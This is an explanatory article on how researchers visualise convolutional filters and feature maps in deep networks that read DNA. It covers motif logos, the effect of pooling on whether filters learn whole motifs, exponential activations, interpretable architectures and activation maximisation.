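# Visualising the feature maps of deep networks trained on genomic and other specialised data

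## Feature maps in networks that read DNA

A deep neural network is a series of layers, each of which performs simple calculations on the numbers from the layer before it. Training on examples sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in those calculations. In a convolutional network, a design biologists adopted from image recognition, the intermediate results are called feature maps. They record where in the input each learned pattern occurs, and how strongly. Drawing a feature map, or the pattern behind it, is one way to find out what a network has learned.

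Geneticists have a practical reason to look inside networks that read DNA. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues note in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) that more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Some of that DNA controls when, and in which cells, genes switch on. If a network predicts this activity from sequence alone, its predictions must rest on something in the sequence. Visualising its feature maps might show biologists a control signal that nobody knew about, or an accident of the training data. Radiologists and other specialists who visualise networks trained on their own data face the same uncertainty.

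### From bases to a feature map

DNA is a sequence of four bases, A, C, G and T, but a network takes numbers as input. One-hot encoding converts each position into a column of four entries, with a 1 in the row for the base present and 0 in the other three. With the rows in alphabetical order, G is (0, 0, 1, 0). A sequence of 600 bases becomes a 4 by 600 grid. Numbering the bases 1 to 4 instead would put C between A and G, an order with no chemical meaning.

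A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, four rows high and a few columns wide. The network lays it over the start of the sequence, multiplies each weight by the entry beneath it, adds up the products, moves the filter one base along and repeats. Take a filter three columns wide, with a weight of 1 for G, then T, then G, and 0 everywhere else. It scores one point per matching base. The sequence TTGTGAC has five windows of three bases:

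| Window | TTG | TGT | GTG | TGA | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bases | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After a bias of −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bias is a constant that the network adds to every score, and here it works as a threshold. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last row is the feature map. TTG matched two bases out of three and has left no trace in it. In symbols, for a filter of width *m* with weights *w* and bias *b*, the entry at position *i* is

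*f*(*i*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*(*j*, *n*) · *x*(*i* + *j* − 1, *n*)),

where *x* is the one-hot grid and the sum runs over the filter's columns *j* = 1 to *m* and the four bases *n*.

The weights in a real filter come from training, rather than from someone writing in a pattern such as GTG. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the prediction error. The resulting weights are fractions, many of them negative, so a wrong base may lower the filter's output a lot at one position and barely at the next. A filter and its feature map together make up a channel, which many papers call a unit or, loosely, a neuron. A layer has many channels; Basset, the network that Kelley, Snoek and Rinn introduced in *Basset* (2016), has 300 in its first layer. The filters of its second layer slide along those 300 feature maps instead of the four rows of bases, so they respond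 to arrangements of first-layer patterns.

### Pooling and receptive fields

Between layers, most of these networks shrink the feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest score in each window of neighbouring entries. If the window covers all five entries of the map above, a single 1 remains, which means that GTG occurs somewhere in the sequence. The sequence GTGAATT has a different feature map, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but the same pooled value, so pooling loses the pattern's exact position. Kelley and colleagues use pooling because it reduces the computation in the next layer and makes the network insensitive to small shifts of a pattern to the left or right.

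The receptive field of an entry is the stretch of input that can affect it. In the first layer it is as wide as the filter, and it widens in later layers. *EvoAug*, a paper on training genomic networks with artificially mutated sequences, describes a network modelled on Basset with filters 19, 11 and 7 entries wide and pooling windows of 3 and then 4 between them. A first-layer entry depends on 19 bases. After the first pooling, each entry covers 21 bases and its neighbour starts 3 bases further on, so a second-layer entry depends on 21 + 10 × 3 = 51 bases. The same arithmetic gives 132 bases for the third layer.

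How much detail deeper layers can distinguish depends on the pooling. Koo and Eddy illustrate this with a toy case in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (2019). One first-layer filter responds to GTG and another to CAC. A 60-base sequence contains three arrangements of these motifs: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and a version with three arbitrary bases between CAC and GTG. With a pooling window of 3, the pooled maps keep enough of the order and spacing for second-layer filters to tell the arrangements apart. With a window of 20, all three produce the same pattern, so no second-layer filter can separate them. A network with light pooling can therefore recognise CACGTG even though no first-layer filter contains it. Pooling also makes deeper channels harder to visualise, because a high score no longer corresponds to one exact stretch of DNA.

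### Motifs, logos and labels

Biologists mostly search the filters for the binding sites of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each factor tends to bind a short pattern, called its motif, that allows some variation. For instance, the factors of the AP-1 complex bind TGASTCA, where S is either C or G.

Biologists describe a motif by lining up many known binding sites and counting how often each base occurs at each position. They then divide each frequency by the frequency expected by chance and take the logarithm, which gives a position weight matrix. If all four bases are equally common in the background, a base found in every site gets a weight of log₂(1/0.25) = 2, a base found in a quarter of them gets 0, and rarer bases get negative weights. Software scans DNA with this matrix by adding up one weight per base, as a first-layer filter does.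 People therefore expect filters to look like motifs, but training doesn't force their weights to resemble log-frequencies.

A sequence logo is a picture of the matrix as a row of stacked letters. The height of the stack at position *i* is its information content in bits,

*I*(*i*) = 2 + Σ *p*(*i*, *n*) log₂ *p*(*i*, *n*),

where *p*(*i*, *n*) is the share of sites with base *n* at that position, and each letter takes a part of the stack in proportion to its share. If every site has the same base, the stack is 2 bits tall. If all four bases are equally common, it has no height at all. An idealised AP-1 logo would have six letters of 2 bits each and, in the middle, a C and a G of half a bit each. Researchers can draw a logo for a filter too, from the stretches of DNA that score highest on it.

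A motif alone is weak evidence of binding. TGASTCA occurs by chance about once every 8,192 positions, or about 370,000 times in a random sequence as long as the human genome. Kelley and colleagues tested Basset on sequences that all had this motif near the centre, so a model that knew only the motif could do no better than guess. Basset's average AUC, the probability that it ranks an accessible sequence above an inaccessible one, was 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The surrounding bases, which a picture of the motif omits, evidently carry much of the signal.

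The standard place to look up a motif is JASPAR, an open database that experts curate by hand. The core collection of its 2026 release, described in *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025), has 2,633 profiles, 1,019 of them from vertebrates. A profile enters that collection only if independent evidence supports it. The profiles are matrices that treat each position as independent of the others and ignore whatever else is bound nearby. To get round these limits, the release adds 1,259 neural networks trained on binding data for 240 human transcription factors, together with the motifs that interpretation software extracted from them. When a motif found in another network matches one of these, the match is partly agreement between two networks, although the curators did require support from test-tube experiments.

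Tomtom, the usual matching tool, aligns a query motif with every motif in a database and calculates how often an equally good alignment would arise by chance. Users set a cutoff that accounts for the many comparisons. Koo and Eddy accept a match with an E-value of up to 0.1, so they expect at most 0.1 matches that good by chance in a search of the whole database. Kelley and colleagues use a q-value of 0.1, which limits the expected share of false matches to 10%. Related factors often have nearly identical motifs, so a match tends to identify a family of proteins rather than a specific member.

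The training labels come from experiments that map activity along the genome. In ChIP-seq, an antibody pulls one kind of protein out of cells along with the DNA attached to it, and sequencing that DNA shows where the protein was bound. Accessibility experiments map the DNA that is not tightly packed. DNase-seq uses an enzyme that cuts open DNA, and ATAC-seq uses one that inserts fragments into it. For Basset, Kelley and colleagues merged DNase-seq results from 164 cell types into 2 million sites, cut out 600 bases around the middle of each, and attached 164 yes-or-no labels, one per cell type. The labels don't mark which of the 600 bases made the DNA accessible. The network has to learn that from the sequences, and it can predict the labels just as well from anything else that correlates with accessibility, including quirks of the experiment. For example, the enzyme in ATAC-seq favours some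 sequences over others, and analysts can correct this bias only in part, according to Nagai, Murphy and colleagues in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026).

Pictures of DNA filters are harder to interpret than pictures of image filters. Anyone can recognise an edge or a wheel, but a viewer who has not learned the motif TGASTCA has to look it up, and a pattern missing from the database may be a discovery, a fragment or noise. Koo and Eddy observe that edges and textures in a photograph matter mainly as parts of larger shapes, whereas in genomics the low-level features are often the main finding and the higher layers add the interactions between them. That is why so much of the genomic work concentrates on the first layer, which is the least interesting one in image recognition.

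### The models, 2015 to 2026

Three models established convolutional networks in genomics. DeepBind (2015) used a single convolutional layer and trained a separate model for each binding experiment. DeepSEA (2015) used three convolutional layers and predicted 919 experimental results from each 1,000-base sequence, so all the predictions shared one set of filters. Basset (2016) used a similar design to predict DNA accessibility and reached an average AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.780 for the best earlier method its developers tested.

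Later models read far more DNA. According to *MUSS* (2026), a paper on gene regulation in single cells, Borzoi takes in 524,000 bases, and AlphaGenome and Evo 2 take in about a million each. To handle such distances, developers added transformers, networks whose attention layers pass information directly between distant positions.

| Model | Input, in bases | Convolutional layers | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
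| DeepBind (2015) | up to 101 | one | binding of one protein |
| DeepSEA (2015) | 1,000 | three | 919 binding, accessibility and histone results |
| Basset (2016) | 600 | three | accessibility in 164 cell types |
| AlphaGenome (2025) | 1 million | at the front, before transformers | 5,930 human genome tracks |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 1 million | throughout, mixed with attention | the next base |
| DNABERT-2 (2023) | variable | none | hidden pieces of the sequence |

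AlphaGenome divides the work as earlier models did. Its convolutional layers first detect short patterns, and transformers then carry information across the whole sequence (Google DeepMind, 2025). In November 2026 the company released a successor that takes a description of the tissue, cell type or cell state as input alongside the DNA (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). The new model needs more computing power and does not yet replace the first, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils AlphaGenome 2 to predict the impact of genetic variants*.

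Evo 2 is a DNA language model, a different family of network that trains on raw sequence without experimental labels. It also contains convolutions, but of a kind that was unusual in 2016. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) describes them as dependent on the input and varied in range. Because their weights change with the sequence, they can't be drawn as a single fixed logo. Other language models have no base-by-base feature map to draw, because their first layer receives tokens, chunks of DNA that usually span several bases, instead of single bases. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models, 26 of which divide DNA into tokens this way.

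The older designs are still in use. *DeepGeSeq*, a software library for genomic models, retrains Basset and DeepSEA on mouse data as one of its demonstrations, and *DNA Language Models* (2026) compares two purely convolutional networks with DNABERT-2. Nagai and colleagues conclude that models trained on experimental labels remain the field's main tools, and that well-tuned convolutional networks match transformers on some tasks. Methods for visualising convolutional channels therefore still apply to current models, though they cover a smaller part of each model than they did of Basset.

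### Detected, used, true

In an invented case, a laboratory trains a network to predict where a transcription factor, F, binds in liver cells. Channel 7 gives high scores wherever the motif of a second factor, K, occurs, and channel 12 gives high scores on stretches rich in G and C. Silencing channel 7 barely changes the predictions, because the later layers give its feature map almost no weight, but silencing channel 12 makes them collapse. When the researchers edit the DNA of living cells, however, destroying K's motif stops F from binding, because K has to open up the DNA first, while changing the share of G and C makes no difference. F's binding sites happened to lie in GC-rich regions, so the network had learned to use GC content as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without causing it.

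The network detects both K's motif and GC-rich DNA, but it uses only the GC-rich DNA to make its predictions. The cell responds only to the motif. A logo of channel 7 would match a JASPAR entry and correctly show how F works, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the network's predictions.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relies on, whether or not the model is right about biology. Biological match is the explanation's agreement with known biology. In the liver case, the explanation that the model relies on GC content is faithful but matches no mechanism of F's binding, while the explanation that it relies on K's motif matches the biology but is unfaithful. Researchers often use biological match as a substitute for faithfulness because they can check it quickly against a database, but this can mislead them.

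Filter logos and feature maps give evidence about what a channel detects. Researchers study what the model uses through attribution maps, which score how much each input position contributed to one prediction, and ablation, which removes or neutralises a channel and measures how the prediction changes. Establishing what is true of the biology requires measurements on altered DNA, which neither method provides. Nagai and colleagues note that dense experiments of this sort are so far feasible only at single sites in the genome or small sets of them.

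Some of Basset's filters matched no known motif and responded to simple sequence composition, such as a high share of G and C. Kelley and colleagues neutralised each filter, found that the composition filters influenced the predictions, and took this as a sign that the DNA around a binding site matters to its function. They may well be right, since accessible sites where transcription factors bind are known to be richer in G and C. But a network relying on GC content as a shortcut would have given the same result.

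## Reading first-layer filters as motifs

Kelley and colleagues drew a picture of every first-layer filter in Basset, which showed them that some filters responded to GC-rich DNA. Drawing filters is the simplest way to visualise a genomic network. It needs no second model, and the pictures have the same format as the entries in a motif database, so researchers often present them as a sign that a network has learned real biology. But whether a filter looks like a motif depends heavily on the network's design and very little on how well the network predicts.

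### From weights to a logo

A sequence logo needs base frequencies, but a filter contains weights. One solution is to rescale the weights. At each position *j* of the filter, the softmax formula turns the four weights into four positive shares that add up to 1:

*p*(*j*, *n*) = exp(*w*(*j*, *n*)) / Σ exp(*w*(*j*, *k*)),

where the sum runs over the four bases *k*. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* describes a softmax-like step of this kind for a network trained on mouse DNase-seq data. The resulting pictures included recognisable motifs of the transcription factors CTCF, SOX9, OCT4 and KLF4.

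Rescaling is quick, but the height of the letters is partly arbitrary. The GTG filter from the previous section has a weight of 1 for each matching base and 0 for the others. Softmax gives the matching base a share of 48%, so the stack is 0.17 bits tall and barely visible. Multiplying the filter's weights and bias by 5 makes every entry in its feature map five times larger, which can be cancelled by dividing the next layer's weights for that map by 5. The predictions stay the same, but the stacks in the logo grow to 1.83 bits.

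Most genomic studies avoid this problem by looking at the DNA that activates the filter. Koo and Eddy slide the filter along each held-out test sequence and record the highest-scoring window. They discard windows that score below 70% of the filter's maximum possible activation or run off the end of the sequence. They then align the remaining windows, which are all as wide as the filter, and make the logo from the share of each base in each column.

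The cutoff varies from study to study. Kelley and colleagues counted windows that reached more than half of the filter's maximum, while *DeepGeSeq* requires 90%. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) found the logos mostly insensitive to the cutoff, although a high one can leave too few different windows to show how much a motif varies.

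Multiplying all the weights by 5 no longer changes the picture, because the same windows pass the cutoff. But the logo now depends on the DNA as well as on the filter. If the filter's weights are all zero at its last position, the logo will still show whichever bases tend to occupy that position in the selected windows. In GC-rich DNA, these will often be G and C. A viewer can't tell from the logo alone whether the filter responds to those bases or they just happen to be there.

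Min, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting enhancers with deep convolutional neural networks*, removed this dependence by not using real DNA. Their filters are 8 bases wide, so there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible windows. They ran every window through each filter and built the motif from those with a positive activation. For Basset's 19-base filters, the same search would cover about 275 billion windows. The method also makes the logo sensitive to the filter's bias. With a bias of −2, the GTG filter responds only to GTG, and each letter is 2 bits tall. With a bias of −1, it also responds to the nine sequences that differ from GTG by one base. If each of the ten sequences counts once, the matching base makes up 70% of every position, and each stack of letters shrinks to 0.64 bits.

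However they draw the logo, researchers who read it as a motif assume that each filter learns one motif and that each motif is learned by only one filter. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues argue in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) that this is generally false, because training without special constraints spreads a motif over many filters and layers.

### What early users found

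In Basset, 45% of the 300 filters significantly matched a motif in CIS-BP, a database of binding motifs. Twelve filters covered different, overlapping parts or variants of the binding site of CTCF, a protein that helps organise the genome's three-dimensional structure. This site is unusually long, at 19 bases. Four filters matched the motif of the AP-1 complex. Many others resembled part of a known motif, but the part was too small to count as a significant match.

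*Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, which introduced the DeepFun network, similarly reports matches for 108 of 300 filters (36%) in one version and 113 (38%) in another. According to Koo and Eddy, the few studies before theirs that counted matches found them for fewer than half of the filters.

Min and colleagues suggested that some of the unmatched filters might be motifs not yet verified by experiment, and the DeepFun paper treats its larger share of unmatched filters as a sign of more new motifs. Another possible explanation is that these filters contain fragments of motifs. It is hard to tell which explanation is right using real DNA, because nobody has a complete list of the motifs in it.

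### Planting the answer

Koo and Eddy therefore made their own data. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 bases and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn at random from the JASPAR motifs of 12 transcription factors. The pool also included each motif's reverse complement, the form it takes on the opposite strand of the DNA, making 24 patterns in total. The network had to predict whether each factor's motif was present. The labels depended only on the motifs, so a network that predicted well must have learned them somewhere.

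The network's first layer has 30 filters, each 19 bases wide, and its second has 128 filters, each five entries wide. Max-pooling follows each of these layers, and a fully connected layer follows the second pooling. Koo and Eddy varied the first pooling window from 1, which means no pooling, to 100. They adjusted the second window to keep the product of the two at 100, so the number of weights stayed constant. They trained each version five times and compared the filters with JASPAR at an E-value cutoff of 0.1.

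| First pooling window | Average AUC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The AUC hardly changes from row to row, but the share of filters that match a planted motif rises from 0.7% with a window of 2 (1 of the 150 filters in five training runs) to 98% with a window of 25 (147 of 150). Both networks predicted the labels almost perfectly, although their logos would suggest that only one had learned the motifs.

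### Why pooling decides

The toy case from the previous section explains the jump. There, the second layer could recover the order of CAC and GTG with a pooling window of 3 but not with one of 20. Both filters are 7 bases wide, so with a window of 3 each pooled entry covers 9 bases and shares 6 with its neighbour. With a window of 20, each entry covers 26 bases and still shares only 6, so CAC and GTG produce the same pair of high scores almost wherever they lie in that stretch.

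Training changes a filter's weights only as long as doing so reduces the prediction error. When the second layer can assemble CACGTG from its halves, the error is already low with half a motif in each first-layer filter, so the adjustments fade out and the filters still contain only fragments. With a wide pooling window, fragments aren't enough to tell the factors apart, so the error stays high and the adjustments continue until the filters contain whole motifs. Koo and Eddy call motifs spread over several filters a distributed representation, and whole motifs in single filters a localist one.

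Even with small pools, CAC and GTG separated by one arbitrary base may activate the same second-layer filter as CACGTG. Training can remove this ambiguity by adding more of the pattern to each first-layer filter or by using extra filters.

Koo and Eddy also tested the explanation by changing other parts of the design. A wide pooling window normally shortens the feature map, which might have been the real cause. So they moved a window of 50 in steps of 2, which blurs positions but produces a map as long as the one from a window of 2. In this version, 89% of the filters matched a planted motif. In another version, they kept the pooling window at 2 and narrowed the second-layer filters from five entries to one, so they could no longer combine neighbouring positions. The match rate rose from 0.7% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy.

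The width of the first-layer filters mattered much less. With filters of 9 bases instead of 19, 98% matched a planted motif at a pooling window of 25 and 3% at a window of 4. Filters of 3 bases are too narrow to cover any of the motifs, yet with a pooling window of 2 the network still reached an AUC of 0.97, because later layers combined the partial motifs. With a window of 50, the later layers couldn't do this, and the AUC fell to 0.65.

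These results undermine the common practice of combining wide first-layer filters with small pooling windows. Developers often choose wide filters in the hope of capturing complete motifs, but small pooling windows remove the need for the filters to learn them. Basset, for example, has 19-base filters and a first pooling window of 3. Koo and Eddy expect such networks to learn distributed representations, in which case pictures of the first layer are not very meaningful.

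### Matches to the wrong motif

The third column of the table shows that matches to a motif database can be misleading. With a pooling window of 4, 45% of the filters matched some JASPAR motif, but only 13% matched one that was in the data. With a window of 2, 36 of the 150 filters had a match, and only one of the matches was right. A researcher who didn't know which motifs were in the data would have reported a list of transcription factors from those 36 matches, nearly all of them irrelevant.

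The wrong matches are too common for chance alone to explain. At an E-value cutoff of 0.1, about one in ten meaningless filters should match a motif by chance, but 23% of filters matched only unplanted motifs with a window of 2, and 33% did with a window of 4. The likely reason is that filters learned fragments of motifs, and a piece of one motif can easily resemble a piece of another. Some of the wrong matches may also be motifs of factors closely related to a planted one.

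The 45% match rate is the same as Basset's by coincidence, because Kelley and colleagues used a different database and cutoff, and their accessible sites contain the motifs of far more than 12 factors. Still, a network can evidently reach a 45% match rate when its filters mostly match the wrong motifs.

The number of matches also depends on the database. *DeepGeSeq* reports that when Basset's design was trained on accessibility data from single mouse cells, 320 of its 600 first-layer filters matched a motif in JASPAR and all 600 matched one in CIS-BP. DeepSEA's design has 320 filters, of which 137 matched a motif in JASPAR and only 97 matched one in CIS-BP. The cutoff was a P-value of 0.05, much looser than an E-value of 0.1, so the 600 out of 600 result reflects the cutoff more than mouse biology.

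One safeguard is to check whether a motif recurs across many networks. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* describes 1,000 networks and keeps only the motifs that filters matched in at least 50 of them. This should remove most of the accidents of a single training run. It protects less against fragments, because many networks can learn the same piece of a motif and match it to the same wrong database entry.

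### Where the whole motifs went

If a network with small pools predicts well, it must assemble the motifs after the first layer. Pooling makes this hard to check, but one version had no pooling after the first layer. Each of its second-layer filters covers 23 bases, and Koo and Eddy drew logos for them by aligning windows in the usual way. Of these filters, 85% matched a planted motif, compared with 0.7% of its first-layer filters.

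They then added a third convolutional layer and delayed the pooling until after it. None of the first-layer filters matched a planted motif, compared with 0.6% of the second-layer filters and 89% of the third-layer filters. Whole motifs appeared in the last layer before pooling blurred their positions, however many layers came before it. Drawing only the first-layer filters of such a network would therefore miss the whole motifs.

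### Real binding sites

Planted motifs are simpler than real binding sites, so Koo and Eddy repeated the comparison on about 294,000 1,000-base human sequences from the DeepSEA data, with ChIP-seq labels for the same 12 factors. There is no definitive list of the motifs in real DNA, so they counted a match as relevant if it was to the known motif of one of the 12 factors.

The pattern was the same, though less extreme. Without pooling, 2% of first-layer filters had a relevant match. This rose to 11% with a pooling window of 2, 51% with a window of 4, and 75% with windows of 10 and 25. In the network without pooling, 63% of second-layer filters had a relevant match, so the motifs again appeared mostly in the second layer rather than the first. Match rates against all of JASPAR were higher, for example 93% with a window of 25. Some of the extra matches may be correct, because other factors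 bind near the 12 that the labels cover.

On real DNA, networks with whole-motif filters performed slightly worse. The AUC was 0.918 without pooling and 0.903 with a pooling window of 25. The area under the precision–recall curve, a stricter measure when positive examples are rare, fell from 0.626 to 0.580. Koo and Eddy attribute this to the wider range of motifs that a distributed representation can capture. Fragments can combine into many patterns, but if every filter holds a whole motif, 30 filters can detect at most 30 motifs. The network with a window of 25 had trouble finding the motifs of Arid3, SP1 and STAT1, all of which appeared in the second layer of the network without pooling.

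### The exponential activation

A wide pooling window also limits the depth of the network, because little of the sequence remains for later layers to process. Koo and Ploenzke found a way to get whole motifs without it. They replaced ReLU in the first layer, and only there, with the exponential function, so that the feature map becomes

*f*(*i*) = exp(*b* + Σ *w*(*j*, *n*) · *x*(*i* + *j* − 1, *n*)).

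A window that scores 4 produces twice the output of a window that scores 2 with ReLU, but e² ≈ 7.4 times the output with the exponential. With the exponential, each additional matching base multiplies the output instead of adding to it, so a complete motif produces a much larger output than a partial one.

Koo and Ploenzke attribute the effect on training to how each activation treats background, the many windows that resemble the motif a little by chance. ReLU passes on their low scores in proportion, and later layers can learn to cancel them. The exponential would amplify any high background scores so strongly that the later layers, which still use ReLU, could hardly correct them. To predict well, the network has to keep background scores low in the first layer, and filters that respond specifically to a motif do this best.

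They tested this on the planted-motif data with 32 first-layer filters. With the exponential activation, 94% of the filters matched a planted motif in a network with a pooling window of 2, and 95% did in a deeper network with four convolutional layers. With ReLU, the same two networks produced essentially no correct matches, though their accuracy was similar. On the real binding data, the exponential raised the share of relevant matches in the deeper network from 1% to 58%.

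They also retrained Basset once with each function. In the exponential version, 62% of the filters matched JASPAR motifs, compared with 37% in the ReLU version. The areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.489 and 0.486, respectively. No one knows how many of the additional matches are correct, but the planted data suggest that exponential filters produce fewer wrong matches.

There is a mathematical reason to use the exponential, but experiments suggest that functions with a similar curve can replace it. If a filter's weights form a position weight matrix in natural logarithms, the exponential of the summed weights is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the window is under the motif than under random DNA. Koo and Ploenzke shifted and rescaled ReLU and two other common functions so that they curved like an exponential for scores between −4 and 4, and these did about as well.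 Simply making ReLU 400 times steeper didn't help. They suspect that a sharp bend away from zero is what matters, because it separates strong scores from weak ones.

The change also makes the feature maps easier to read. In the deeper network with exponential activation, the first-layer maps have sharp peaks where the motifs lie. Koo and Ploenzke measured how well the highest scores separated planted sites from the rest of a sequence. The average AUC was 0.889, about the same as the 0.884 from scanning with the true position weight matrices. For the ReLU network it was 0.391, worse than guessing. A ReLU feature map from such a network is therefore a poor guide to where the motifs are, even when the network's predictions are excellent.

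### Networks built to be read

Some developers have since designed whole networks around readable filters. Novakovsky et al. (2023) note that filter pictures depend heavily on choices such as pooling and filter size, and that it is hard to see from them how a model combines its patterns. Their network, *ExplaiNN*, has many small units, each with a single 19-base filter, an exponential activation and its own small set of later layers. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so each unit's weight is visible, but the network can't combine information from different filters before that sum.

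Tseng and colleagues kept ReLU and added a penalty to the training objective of their network, ARGMINN. At each position in a sequence, the penalty applies if the filter with the highest activation and another filter active nearby have non-zero weights over the same bases. It is proportional to the other filter's activation and to the size of both sets of overlapping weights. This discourages two filters from learning the same motif, or alternate letters of one motif. A second penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The first penalty discourages overlap but doesn't forbid it, and two filters can still each learn half of a long motif.

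Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN's motifs with those from an ordinary convolutional network, from ExplaiNN and from a method that clusters attribution scores. ARGMINN generally missed the fewest known relevant motifs and learned the fewest duplicates. In a model of where the factor FOXA2 binds in a liver cancer cell line, the closest database match was a relevant motif for four of ARGMINN's filters and two of the ordinary network's. For real data, the list of relevant motifs comes from earlier biological knowledge, so these comparisons measure how well the learned motifs match what was already known.

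### Filters in front of attention layers

Newer models put attention layers on top of convolutional ones. The attention layers assign a weight to each pair of positions, and researchers hope to read these weights as interactions between motifs. That only works if the convolutional channels represent motifs.

Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, tested this with the planted-motif data. They built three kinds of front end. The first had one convolutional layer with a pooling window of 24. The second had two, with pooling windows of 4 and 6. The third had one convolutional layer with a pooling window of 4, followed by a recurrent layer that reads the sequence step by step in both directions. They added different attention modules on top of these, up to four transformer layers deep. They trained each combination ten times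 and analysed the three most accurate runs, since the deepest versions sometimes failed to train.

Whether the filters learned whole motifs depended mostly on the front end, and adding attention changed little. With a window of 24, they learned whole motifs with either activation function, but with the smaller windows they needed the exponential activation. The rate of wrong database matches was about the same for both functions, so exponential filters tended to learn either the right motif or nothing recognisable. Ghotra and colleagues conclude that when the filters contain fragments, attention layers help assemble motifs as well as relate them to one another. A researcher could then mistake a strong attention weight between two halves of one binding site for cooperation between two proteins.

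Attention weights can be unreliable even when the filters are clean. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics*, another study on synthetic data, found that attention weights on individual sequences are noisy and suggest many false interactions, whatever the network's design.

In 2025, *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* reported a broader test, which simulated more than 1,000 sets of rules by which motifs might determine an outcome and measured how well different networks recovered them. Its conclusions were more optimistic than Koo and Eddy's. It found that a single convolutional layer is enough to discover motifs, and that most designs, including those with attention, recurrent layers or stacked convolutions, can model both motifs and their interactions.

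The two sets of results are more compatible than they first seem, because a network whose only convolutional layer must detect the motifs has little opportunity to assemble them later, just as it does with wide pooling. The optimistic conclusion depends on motifs generating the outcome, which is true by construction in a simulation but cannot be guaranteed in an experiment on living cells. The study also compared motifs read from the filters with motifs obtained from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The two methods found overlapping but different sets, so a motif missing from the filters may still appear when researchers analyse the whole network.

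### How far a logo can be trusted

A clean logo is good evidence that a channel detects a pattern. If the network has a wide first pooling window or an exponential activation, a database match is also reasonably good evidence that the pattern is a motif in the training data. In a network with small pools and ReLU, a match alone is weak evidence even that the motif is in the data.

In either case, the logo does not show how the network uses the channel. Later layers may give the channel almost no weight, as in the liver example of the previous section, or use it to lower a prediction. In a network with many outputs, such as Basset, the logo also does not show which outputs the channel affects. Kelley and colleagues estimated this separately by neutralising each filter, and the DeepResolve method ranks filters by optimising the feature maps themselves.

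A missing logo is even less informative. The network with a pooling window of 2 had learned all 12 factors' motifs well enough for an AUC of 0.966, but its first layer showed practically none of them. An unmatched filter does not necessarily represent a new motif either. When Koo and Eddy raised the number of filters from 30 to 120 in the network with a window of 25, the share matching a planted motif fell from 98% to 89%. They think that the filters with the best random starting weights learned the motifs first, which lowered the error so much that training hardly changed the rest.

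A test on planted motifs can show whether a network design produces readable filters, provided that researchers use the same design for their real data. In *DeepGeSeq*'s test, a network with a first pooling window of 30 recovered all four planted motifs. The Basset and DeepSEA designs that the paper later interprets have windows of 3 and 4, so the test offers little reassurance about their logos.

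The number of filters that learn a motif doesn't reliably indicate how important the motif is. In Basset, CTCF had the most filters, 12, and was also the most influential factor when Kelley and colleagues measured influence directly. But CTCF's site is exceptionally long, and the filters covered different parts of it. In Koo and Eddy's data, some motifs had more filters than others even though all were equally common and equally important. Koo and Eddy attribute this to how easily the network learns each motif from random starting weights. In the DeepGeSeq test, two of the 20 filters learned the motif of the same factor, CEBPB, although one would have been enough.

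## Generating inputs that excite a channel

Activation maximisation searches for an artificial input that makes the value of a chosen channel, or of one of the network's outputs, as large as possible. Because it computes this input from scratch, it avoids two limits of logos built from high-scoring DNA. Those logos can only show sequences from the test set, and pooling makes them hard to draw for deeper channels.

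### Climbing to a strong response

Training adjusts a network's weights while the examples stay fixed. Activation maximisation does the reverse, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search usually starts from a grid of random numbers. At each step, the computer works out how much the activation would rise if each entry rose slightly, and moves every entry a little in the direction that helps. In symbols, the grid *x* changes by

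*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂/∂*x* [*a*(*x*) − *λ* Σ *x*²],

where *a*(*x*) is the activation, *η* is the step size and *λ* is the strength of a penalty on large entries. Without the penalty, some entries could grow for ever.

The GTG filter used earlier, with a weight of 1 for each matching base and a bias of −2, is simple enough to work through by hand. In this example, all 12 entries start at 0.25, *η* is 0.1, *λ* is 0.5, and the search maximises the score before ReLU.

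| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for G, T and G | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.738 | 0.996 |
| The nine other entries | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.087 | 0.001 |

The search ends at the one-hot grid for GTG. Maximising the output after ReLU would have failed from this start, because the starting score is 3 × 0.25 − 2 = −1.25, which ReLU turns into 0. Small changes to the grid leave the output at 0, so the search has no gradient to follow.

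For a single filter, the best grid under this penalty is the filter's own weights divided by 2*λ*, so in the first layer the method only redraws the weights. It becomes useful in deeper layers, where no single grid of weights describes the response. The penalised response in those layers usually has many maxima, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the search can only be expected to find a local maximum. Different starting grids may therefore produce different pictures of the same channel.

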